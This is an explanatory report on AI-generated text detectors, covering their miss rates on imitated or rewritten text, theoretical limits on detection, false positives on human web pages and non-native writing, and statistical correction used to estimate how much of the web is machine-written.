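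The researchers also tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 400 rewrites from each version, counting a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it "fully human-written". Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. GPT-5's rewrites were the easiest for Pangram to detect, although they had evaded most of the researchers' own out-of-date detectors. Across all 23 versions, the miss rate was not significantly related to release date.

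*LLMTrace* (2025) found that one of its detectors did better on newer generators, with F1 rising by 0.109 per year of release date. The paper cautions against attributing this to newness, because the oldest generators in the test were small open models that were rare in the detector's training data, whereas the newer commercial models produced text similar to that data.

### Plain prompts and imitation

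Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors in 2026 on text from three recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For comparison, it collected 495 passages from before 2022, five from each of 99 human authors. A third of the authors were bloggers, a third fiction writers and a third scientists.

Each model saw five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a topic it chose. It then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 passages of each kind, nearly all about 500 words long. Because the topics matched, they are unlikely to explain a difference in detection between the two kinds. The table shows the share of machine passages that each detector missed.

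| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Style imitation | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitation, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitation, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitation, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Imitation by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Imitation by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 14% | 14% |

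With plain prompts, the detectors missed machine-generated text in three of 891 verdicts, so these models were not hard to detect by default. Adding five sample passages to the prompt made their text harder to detect, especially in scientific writing. The hardest model to detect depended on the detector. Pangram and GPTZero missed Gemini's text most often, while Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's most often.

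Pangram and GPTZero can return a "mixed" verdict for a text that seems part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted this verdict as a miss because a model had written every word. If it counted as a detection, Pangram's miss rate for imitations would fall from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. These lower figures apply to a curator who removes mixed pages. Pangram and GPTZero returned no mixed or AI verdicts on the human passages, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of them.

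The breakdowns are based on few passages. Pangram did worst on scientific passages written by Gemini, missing 16 of 33, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true miss rate from about 33% to 65%. Epoch AI also used each detector's default threshold. Huang and colleagues caught far more machine-written proofs after resetting Pangram's threshold, so some of the scientific imitations might be detectable with a different threshold. The test covered only one way of making text harder to detect, and did not include paraphrasing tools or manual editing.

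Pangram 3.3.2 caught every passage that models wrote from a plain prompt in Epoch AI's test, but missed between a quarter and a half of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewritten abstracts in each scientific field. The rewrites kept a human author's content, were about half as long as Epoch AI's passages and came from a different set of models. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. A curator can't rely on either figure alone, because the web contains both kinds of text.

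### A limit on any detector

These tests measure particular detectors. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked what the best possible detector could achieve. Let M(x) be the probability that a model writes text x, and H(x) the probability that a person does. The total variation distance between the two is

TV = ½ Σₓ |M(x) − H(x)|.

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. Suppose there are only three possible reviews of a restaurant. People write them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, and a model writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Then TV = ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

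Whatever set of texts a detector flags, its sensitivity s can exceed its false-positive rate f by at most TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve of s against f, so

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(f + TV, 1) df = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

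A curator who can tolerate only 1% false positives would miss about half of the machine text, even with a detector whose AUROC is 0.875.

The formula is a theorem, but the prediction that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better models have a smaller TV. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption by estimating the distance between web text and the output of the four GPT-2 models, and the estimate fell as model size increased. Because there are too many possible texts to count, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This hides most differences in word choice, so the estimates may be far below the true distances. All four were also base models, which learn to reproduce human text. Post-training has a different goal, and it made models easier to detect.

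### More text as a remedy

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV for one sentence does not make detection impossible, because a detector can combine many sentences. For n independent samples from the same source, the distance is

TVₙ = 1 − exp(−nI + o(n)),

where I is a measure of how much the two distributions differ, and o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible relative to n. As long as the distributions are not identical, I is positive and TVₙ approaches 1. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², the same kind of relationship as in Janga and Zhan's formula for text length.

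Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The TV for one sentence is then 0.1. The best detector counts the sentences that contain the phrase, with approximately these results.

| Independent sentences | AUROC | Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

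Sentences on one page are not independent, since they share a topic and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples and show that a detector needs more text when samples are dependent. Their main example is a social media account, where a detector can pool evidence across many posts. A curator judging a single web page has no further samples, unless they can assume that other pages on the same site have the same origin.

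Some of their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. In one, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages together instead of one. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a second independent passage should have raised it only to about 0.81. The larger increase may be due to the same passages appearing in both the training and test pairs. In another experiment, the estimated AUROC of the best detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. With only 500 passages of each kind, most six-word sequences occur once, so even two sets of human articles would look almost completely different.

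Recent evidence shows that present chatbots are far from the limit. Since s − f can't exceed TV, a good detector's results give a lower estimate of TV. Detectors trained on the right version caught a median of 99.9% of rewritten abstracts at a 1% false-positive rate, which implies a TV of about 0.99. Even for Muse-Glimmer, they caught 97.4%, which implies a TV of at least 0.96. The out-of-date detector caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites because of the data it was trained on, even though a much better detector was possible. Longer abstracts would probably not have helped, because it relied on the wrong signs.

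Results from fine-tuning on human writing support Sadasivan and colleagues better. In *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuning GPT-4o lowered the accuracy of the ideal-conditions detector by nearly 30 points, to roughly 70%. This detector had suitable training data, so the fine-tuned posts were probably closer to human ones. With equal numbers of human and machine posts, 70% accuracy means s − f is 0.4, so TV is at least 0.4. By Chakraborty and colleagues' reasoning, several posts from the same account should be much easier to classify than one.

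### Short texts and human editing

Short texts were already harder to detect in the GPT-2 studies. Clark and colleagues reported accuracy about 15% lower on documents of 500 characters. Solaiman and colleagues' RoBERTa detector reached 90% accuracy at roughly 100 tokens, or 70 English words, and did better on short texts when its training examples varied in length.

A detector with 90% accuracy can miss many machine-generated texts when its threshold is set to keep false positives rare. If human and machine scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the detector makes both kinds of error 10% of the time, raising the threshold to allow only 1% false positives reduces sensitivity from 90% to about 59%. The amount of text a detector needs also depends on how well it is matched to the generator. The ideal-conditions detector was at least 99% accurate on social media posts from models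 without fine-tuning, even though social media posts are usually short.

Human editing makes machine text harder to detect because it replaces some of the wording that detectors use as evidence. Expert editing lowered EditLens's score by 0.33 on average, for example, which could move a text from "AI-generated" to "AI-edited". A curator who removes only "AI-generated" texts would then miss it.

A simple model shows how quickly misses could increase with editing. In the model, a detector averages its scores over all the words and catches 95% of unedited machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. A person then replaces a share r of the words. If the new words score like typical human ones and the spread of scores stays the same, the gap between the average human and machine scores shrinks to 1 − r times its original size.

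| Share of words replaced | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 37% |

With half the words replaced, the text would have to be four times as long to restore 95% sensitivity. The same dilution occurs when someone pastes a machine-written section into their own page, so a longer page is easier to classify only if the added text is also machine-written. Real editors don't choose words at random, so someone who removes the phrases that sound most like a chatbot could lower the score more than the table suggests, while someone who only corrects facts and names might barely change it.

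## Whose human writing is mistaken for machine text?

A detector's false positive rate depends on the human writing it scores. A detector that wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the human texts in a test can wrongly flag several times that percentage of ordinary web pages, and most of those errors can be on one kind of page.

### Error rates in a controlled test

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open RoBERTa detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 text. The 1,992 human passages date from before 2020 and consist of 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage.

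With a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the RoBERTa detector 95%. Jabarian and Imas also chose a threshold for each genre that gave the largest gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and the commercial detectors did slightly worse with these thresholds. On Amazon reviews, which average 80 words, the false-positive rate was 2.4% for GPTZero, 1.7% for Originality.ai and 0.5% for Pangram.

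A shared threshold of 0.5 is a poor way to compare detectors, because each company scales its scores differently. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap", in which the user sets every detector's threshold to meet the same limit on false positives, then compares how much machine text the detectors miss. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Detector | Machine text missed, cap of 0.5% | Machine text missed, cap of 1% |
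|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Only Pangram caught nearly all the text from every model while keeping false positives within the 0.5% cap. GPTZero failed completely at that cap because it scored about 14 human passages (0.7%) as high as machine texts, so any threshold that avoids flagging those passages also misses the machine texts. A 1% cap allows those 14 errors, so GPTZero works well again.

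Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds and measured errors on the same passages, so error rates on new text could exceed the cap. Their sample is also too small to confirm very low rates, because even with no errors in 1,992 passages, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.15%. Half the passages come from novels, and all of them come from public datasets that the detectors' developers may have used for training.

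### Web pages from before 2022

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on the kind of text a curator would filter. Their control pages come from 30 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and the end of 2021. Language models had written very little of the web by then, so the researchers count every flagged page as an error.

Open Pangram and Binoculars used thresholds set to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On English-only control pages, open Pangram flagged 4.5% and Binoculars 3.0%. On bilingual pages, where Common Crawl's software detected English and at least one other language, open Pangram flagged 28.5% and Binoculars 2.8%.

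A page can be tagged bilingual because of a menu or footer in a second language, even if the article is entirely in English, so the 28.5% figure is not an error rate for bilingual writers. Binoculars' ordinary result on the same pages suggests that they are not especially machine-like. Open Pangram is meant for English, which may partly explain the figure, but the study doesn't test this.

Error rates also varied among English-only pages.

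| English-only control pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org sites | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least central sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |

"Central" sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, are linked to by many other well-linked sites. Binoculars makes fewer errors on longer pages, as expected, because its score averages over tokens. Open Pangram makes the most errors on the longest pages, so a shortage of text can't be the main cause of its errors.

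Open Pangram's false positives also cluster within domains. Visokay and colleagues think the detector may be reacting to site templates, the material repeated across a site's pages, rather than to what each page says. A curator who filters with the detector could therefore remove most pages from some sites and none from others. Clustering also makes a small check unreliable, because a few hundred pages from a handful of sites may include none from the affected sites.

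Invisible formatting can change whether a detector flags a text as machine-generated. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) trained a detector on Czech text and ran it on essays by Czech schoolchildren, 28% of which it wrongly flagged. When the researchers replaced the essays' non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, with ordinary ones, the false-positive rate rose to 58%. The training data contained no non-breaking spaces, so the researchers suspect that the detector had learned to treat rare characters in general as a sign of human writing.

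The commercial detector Pangram 4 makes far fewer errors, flagging only two of the 20,100 control pages. Neither was among the 1,593 that open Pangram flagged, and Pangram 4 found no AI-written or AI-assisted segment in any of those 1,593. Open Pangram's high error rate therefore comes from the detector, not from machine writing on the pages. Pangram 4's result suggests a true error rate below 0.04%, although pages of this age favour Pangram, which trains on human text from the same period. Pangram gave the researchers free credits, but they report that it had no say in their research decisions.

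Cost is one reason a curator might still use the open model. In Jabarian and Imas's price comparison, Pangram charged about 2.3 cents for a news article of roughly 460 words. At that price, scoring the 1.59 billion pages with enough text in an average crawl would cost about $36 million.

### A different source of news

A detector can lose accuracy on new human text even when the genre stays the same. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on text generated with 37 decoding settings. The human texts in its test were BBC News articles. When they replaced these with articles from CCNews, a large archive of online news, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 96% to 72%.

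The study reports only accuracy, but if half the test texts were human and the detector still caught 96% of the machine texts, it must have wrongly flagged about 52% of the CCNews articles. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the detector had mostly overfitted to the human texts in its training data, only about a tenth of which came from news.

Some detectors rarely mistake CCNews articles for machine text. Jabarian and Imas took their 300 news articles from this archive, and even with thresholds chosen for each genre, Pangram wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of them and GPTZero 1%. A curator who trains a small classifier on one or two collections should expect results closer to those of Dubois and colleagues.

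### Writers using a second language

The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against a group of writers comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the eighth-graders' essays.

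Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), adds that all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and that 89 of the 91 (98%) were flagged by at least one detector. A later review, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), mistakenly attributes the 98% figure to a single detector.

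The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that a limited vocabulary made them too predictable. To test this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT edit the TOEFL essays to use words more typical of a native speaker. The detectors then flagged far fewer of them, although a model had now edited every essay. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays led the detectors to flag more of them. The experiment is good evidence that vocabulary affected those detectors' results. The original comparison is weaker evidence about second-language writers in general, because the two groups also differed in age, schooling and essay topics.

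Later tests found smaller differences between native and non-native writers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, tested its own product after the 2023 study. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant gap only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends.

Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, another commercial detector, on the essays from the 2023 study. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. This is a clear improvement on the best of the seven detectors in 2023, which flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but a gap of 23 points between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with the essays' perplexity, so low perplexity can't explain the remaining errors.

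Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of 100 essays by non-native speakers and 1% of 100 essays by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays were also less predictable on average, the reverse of the English result. They attribute this to grammatical errors, which make text less predictable and so counteract the effect of a small vocabulary. Czech has many word endings, which create more opportunities for such errors. The most proficient learners wrote more predictable Czech than the other learners, so a detector that relies on perplexity could become more likely to flag learners as they improve.

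In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared documents by non-native English writers with versions revised by native-speaking editors, rather than comparing different groups of people. The editors did the revisions for Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. About 105,000 of these pairs date from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as the period before ChatGPT. Both versions in a pair have the same author and content, so any difference in a detector's scores comes from the editing.

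The researchers ran 13 openly available detectors on the documents. False-positive rates on the unedited versions ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word. These extremes are weak evidence about non-native writing, because the researchers rescaled every detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then used the same threshold of 0.5, which was wrong for some detectors.

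The change after editing is more informative. The detector trained on the MAGE dataset wrongly flagged 16.7% of the unedited documents and 7.6% of the edited ones, while Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different changes for both detectors, but in the same directions. The MAGE detector's scores also fell more with heavier editing, by an average of 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and 0.21 in the most edited fifth.

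The same polishing therefore helps a writer with one detector and hurts them with another. The study has no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show how much false-positive rates differ between native and non-native writers. But its results suggest that a single "non-native false-positive rate" for all detectors is meaningless.

The genre of a text can matter more than the writer's first language. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency detector, mostly on news and magazines. It flagged 9% of Czech essays by non-native speakers and 6% of those by native speakers, but 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. Another detector, Plagramme, flagged only 4% of the abstracts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites studies from 2023 in which detectors often misclassified literature reviews, perhaps because such reviews are formulaic. It also cites a rate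 of more than 8% for human-written medical informatics manuscripts flagged in some types of journal.

There is even less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes the evidence that detectors confuse autistic writing with AI text as anecdotal. The Common Crawl control pages can't supply the missing evidence because they rarely show which group an author belongs to.

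### What a filter would remove

The control measurements show how much human writing a curator would lose by deleting every page that open Pangram flags. Visokay and colleagues estimate, after correcting for detector errors, that in August 2026 machine-written or machine-edited text appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages, 20.2% of bilingual pages and 17.0% of pages without English. Open Pangram detects 72.5% of fully machine-written text in English and 36.3% in other languages. Its results imply that it flags almost no human writing on pages without English, for which it uses a separate threshold.

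Of a million English-only pages, 328,000 are machine-written and 672,000 are human-written. The filter removes 0.725 × 328,000 ≈ 238,000 machine-written pages and 0.045 × 672,000 ≈ 30,000 human-written ones. The table gives the same calculation for each kind of page.

| Per million pages | English-only | Bilingual | No English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine pages before filtering | 328,000 | 202,000 | 170,000 |
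| Machine pages removed | 238,000 | 146,000 | 62,000 |
| Human pages removed | 30,000 | 227,000 | almost none |
| Machine share of what remains | 12% | 9% | 12% |

About 11% of the English-only pages the filter removes are human-written, compared with about 61% of the bilingual pages it removes.

English-only pages make up about 36% of the crawl, bilingual pages 25% and pages without English 37%. If a curator filtered the whole crawl, bilingual pages would account for about 84% of the human pages lost, and their share of human pages would fall from 27% to 21%. The share of pages without English would rise, but only because the detector flags so few of them, and most of the machine text in those languages would stay.

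These figures are rough for several reasons:

- The sensitivity of 72.5% comes from texts that a model wrote entirely, while the web estimates also include pages that a model only edited. Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text with any AI involvement ranged from 66% to 100% across benchmarks. At 66%, the filter would remove 216,000 machine pages per million English-only pages instead of 238,000.
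- No benchmark measures sensitivity on bilingual pages, so the table uses the English figure.
- The figure for other languages combines several languages and uses machine text from 2023-era models. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that the researchers had no labelled text for.
- The false-positive rates are averages for pages from 2019 to 2021, and clustering would make the losses very uneven between sites.

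The number of human pages removed doesn't depend on the sensitivity, so the first three problems have little effect on it.

Detectors differ in which human writing they would remove. Among English-only pages, open Pangram would remove most heavily from long pages, commercial sites and the web's best-connected sites, while Binoculars would remove more from short pages and from government and university sites. A curator who wants to keep official or educational writing might therefore prefer open Pangram, provided they handle bilingual pages separately.

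Another option is to delete only the pages that both detectors flag. Their errors on human text are almost unrelated, and both flagged only 5,278 (0.3%) of 1.77 million English-only and bilingual control pages. However, requiring both flags leaves more machine text in the data. On the RAID benchmark, this rule caught 58% of the machine texts, compared with 72% for open Pangram alone. On texts that people had written together with a model, it caught 34%, compared with 94% for open Pangram alone.

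### Is human writing becoming more machine-like?

Error rates from before 2022 apply to today's human writing only if human writing hasn't changed since then. If people pick up habits from the chatbots they use, detectors could flag more of the text they write themselves.

Park and colleagues suggest that recent writing increasingly resembles the text that detectors learn from. Their evidence is that professional editing now changes detector scores less. Editing lowered MAGE's scores by an average of 0.130 in documents from 2018 to 2022, but by only 0.031 in those from 2023 to 2025. It raised Fast-DetectGPT's scores by an average of 0.038 in the earlier documents and 0.013 in the later ones. A simpler explanation is that many authors now have a chatbot polish their drafts before an editor sees them, which leaves the editor less to change. In that case, the smaller changes in score would reflect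 undisclosed machine editing rather than a change in how people write.

Al Ali and colleagues found a similar pattern in Czech thesis abstracts. Plagramme flagged 4 of 100 abstracts from 2020 and 2021, and 11 of 100 from 2023 to 2025. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers note that the higher figure may reflect real AI use. The average predictability of the abstracts barely changed between the two periods, which does not support the idea of a general drift in style.

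To separate the two explanations, researchers need recent texts that they know people wrote unaided. AITDNA, one of the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, includes 95 English essays and scientific texts that recruited writers produced without AI. But 95 texts are too few to detect a modest change, since a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 3%.

A curator who tests a detector only on old pages would not notice such a drift. If open Pangram's false-positive rate on new English-only pages had doubled to 9%, the filter would remove about 60,000 human pages per million instead of 30,000, but a test on pages from before 2022 would still show a rate of 4.5%.

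## How can detector errors be corrected for over a whole corpus?

A detector too weak to judge a single page can still help estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written. A curator who knows how often it flags human texts and how often it flags machine texts can use the total number of flags to estimate how many texts a model wrote, though not which ones.

### From flags to a share

With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the flagged share of the whole collection is

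p = sb + f(1 − b).

The curator can count p and wants to know b. Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = (s − f)b, so

b = (p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a poor detector catches 60% of machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In a collection that is 25% machine-written, it flags 22.5% of the texts, and a third of those flags are wrong. The formula still recovers the right share: (0.225 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.25.

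Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(s − f)². Mistakes in the assumed error rates also distort the estimate more when s − f is small. If the assumed false-positive rate is one point too low, the estimate is too high by (1 − b)/(s − f) points, which is 1.5 in the example. If the assumed sensitivity is one point too low, the estimate is too high by only b/(s − f) points, or 0.5. When machine text is rare, it is therefore more important to measure the false-positive rate accurately than the sensitivity.

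The formula gives a negative result if the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to count similar review comments, sets negative results to zero. Correction is harder when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that raised no flags in a batch of conversations, and concludes that no correction could recover the true share of problems. Similarly, if a detector can't recognise a model's text, a collection full of that text would get the same result as a collection with no machine text.

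Some studies correct for only one kind of error. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated the machine-written share of papers on the preprint server arXiv. They measured the false-positive rate, f, on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumed that the detector missed almost nothing, which reduces the formula to (p − f)/(1 − f). If the detector catches only 70% of machine text, the estimate is about 30% too low. Pangram missed many of the rewritten abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, so such an estimate is best read as a lower bound.

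### When raw flags reverse a ranking

Without a correction, even a comparison between two groups can rank them in the wrong order. The table illustrates this by calculating how many pages open Pangram would flag, using the machine-written shares that Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026. The flags are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that the detector's sensitivity stays fixed at its benchmark value and its false-positive rate at the value for pages from before 2022.

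| Pages | Machine-written share | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | 32.8% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 26.8% |
| Bilingual | 20.2% | 72.5% | 28.5% | 37.4% |
| No English | 17.0% | 36.3% | almost 0% | 6.2% |

English-only pages contain far more machine text than bilingual pages, but counting flags alone would make bilingual pages appear to contain the most. It would also make English-only pages appear to contain more than four times as much machine text as pages without English, when they contain about twice as much.

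Using a single correction for all pages would make matters worse. Applying the error rates for English-only pages to the bilingual flags would give an estimate of 48%. Curators therefore need separate error rates for each group they want to compare.

### A model of the crawlable web

Visokay and colleagues built a statistical model that makes this correction for many groups at once. Their sample has 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they drew 20,000 domains from six tiers of centrality, including every domain in the top tier, then drew random pages from each domain. This overrepresents central sites, so they weighted the results by the number of pages of each kind in the snapshot. They grouped pages by language, length, centrality and top-level domain (such as .com or .gov).

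Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored the English-only and bilingual ones. The researchers chose detectors of different kinds so that their errors would be largely unrelated. If they are, the chance that both detectors flag a page is

b s₁s₂ + (1 − b) f₁f₂,

where the subscripts refer to the two detectors. Similar expressions give the chance of a flag from only one of them or from neither. The model finds the values of b, s and f that together best explain how often each outcome occurs. It is a Bayesian model, so it starts from a plausible range for each value, and its final intervals include the uncertainty about the error rates.

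Flags alone aren't enough to estimate all these values. The control pages from before 2022 determine the false-positive rates, but sensitivity has to come from benchmarks with labelled machine text.

One of those benchmarks was EditLens, whose training portion Pangram had used to train the open detector. The detector did almost perfectly on the EditLens test texts, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar pages. When the researchers left these texts out, its measured sensitivity to fully machine-written English fell from 0.899 to 0.725. Sensitivity is in the denominator of the correction, so the higher figure would have made the web look less machine-written than it is. In the illustration above, using 0.899 would lower the estimate for English-only pages from 32.8% to 26.1%.

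The assumption of unrelated errors holds for human text but not for machine text. On RAID, open Pangram misses 28.0% of machine texts and Binoculars misses 27.3%. If these misses were unrelated, 7.6% of the texts would be missed by both detectors, but the published counts imply about 13%. The model therefore overstates how strongly the lack of a flag from either detector indicates human writing, which biases the estimate downwards. Visokay and colleagues expect this effect to be small but have not measured it. They left out Pangram 4 because its misses overlap even more with open Pangram's, and adding it would have counted the same evidence twice.

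Binoculars contributed little. It caught between 34% and 73% of the machine text in the English benchmarks, but in the most recent snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged. The English estimates therefore depend mainly on open Pangram, and the estimate for pages without English depends on it entirely.

Open Pangram's sensitivity is less certain than its benchmark figure of 72.5% suggests. For some groups of English pages, the model estimates a gap of 0.97 between the detector's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, which requires a sensitivity of at least 97%. The model then lowers this to roughly 93% for snapshots after 2021. If the benchmark figure were right for the web, the same flags would imply more machine text, raising the English-only share from 33% to about 43% in a rough calculation with a false-positive rate of 4.5%.

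### About a quarter of pages

The model estimates that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contain text that a language model wrote or edited, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Machine text is most common on obscure sites. It appears on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most central one. The two least central tiers contain about 70% of all pages and account for 79% of the increase in machine text since 2021. Commercial domains have far more machine text than official ones, with 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Differences in language, length and centrality explain only part of the gap between .com and .gov, which narrows from 23.6 to 18.9 points when every kind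 of domain is given the same mix of pages on those three measures.

Long pages seem to contain machine text about twice as often as short ones (30.2% versus 15.2%). This comparison is less certain because the model assumes that the detectors are equally sensitive at every length, but detectors usually miss machine text more often when it is short.

The narrow interval around 23.6% depends on the model's assumption that the detectors' error rates could shift only once, after 2021. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in 15 versions of the model that kept this shift and allowed the machine-written share to change over time. A version without the shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

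In a pilot on part of the data, the researchers let the error rates change gradually instead, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. Flags can rise because of more machine writing or more false positives, and the sample has no recent pages of known origin to tell the two apart. If people have started to write more like chatbots, part of the measured growth could be false positives.

A small error also seems to remain at the other end of the series. The model puts the share of machine text in December 2021 at about 1.9%, although Pangram 4 found almost none on pages from that period. The estimate probably still counts some of open Pangram's false positives as machine writing.

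### What other studies count

Other estimates from 2026 range from 10% to 50%, mostly because they count different things. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. It flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

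In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing company Graphite studied 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl. It averaged the results of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and counted an article as AI-written only if a model seemed to have written most of it. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive had captured for the first time, and ran Pangram 3 on the longest paragraph of each.

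| Study | Texts counted | Machine-written share | Corrects for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | 24% | Yes, both kinds |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% | No |
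| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived in early 2025 | 35% | No |

The largest difference is between all pages and new pages. A crawl from 2026 still contains pages from 2015, so the machine-generated share is much lower among all pages than among recent ones. A curator who downloads a whole crawl needs the share among all pages, while one who adds only recent pages needs the share among those. This distinction also helps to reconcile Graphite's finding that the share among new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025 with Visokay and colleagues' finding that growth across the whole web has sped up. The overall share can keep rising while the share among new pages stays flat, as long as new pages keep replacing old ones.

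Pew's 10% is well below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages, even though both studies use open Pangram. Pew included very short pages and scored all the text on a page, even menus and footers. It also used a threshold that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their setup would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if they didn't extract the main text. Part of the gap remains unexplained because 10% is below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing Pew's result.

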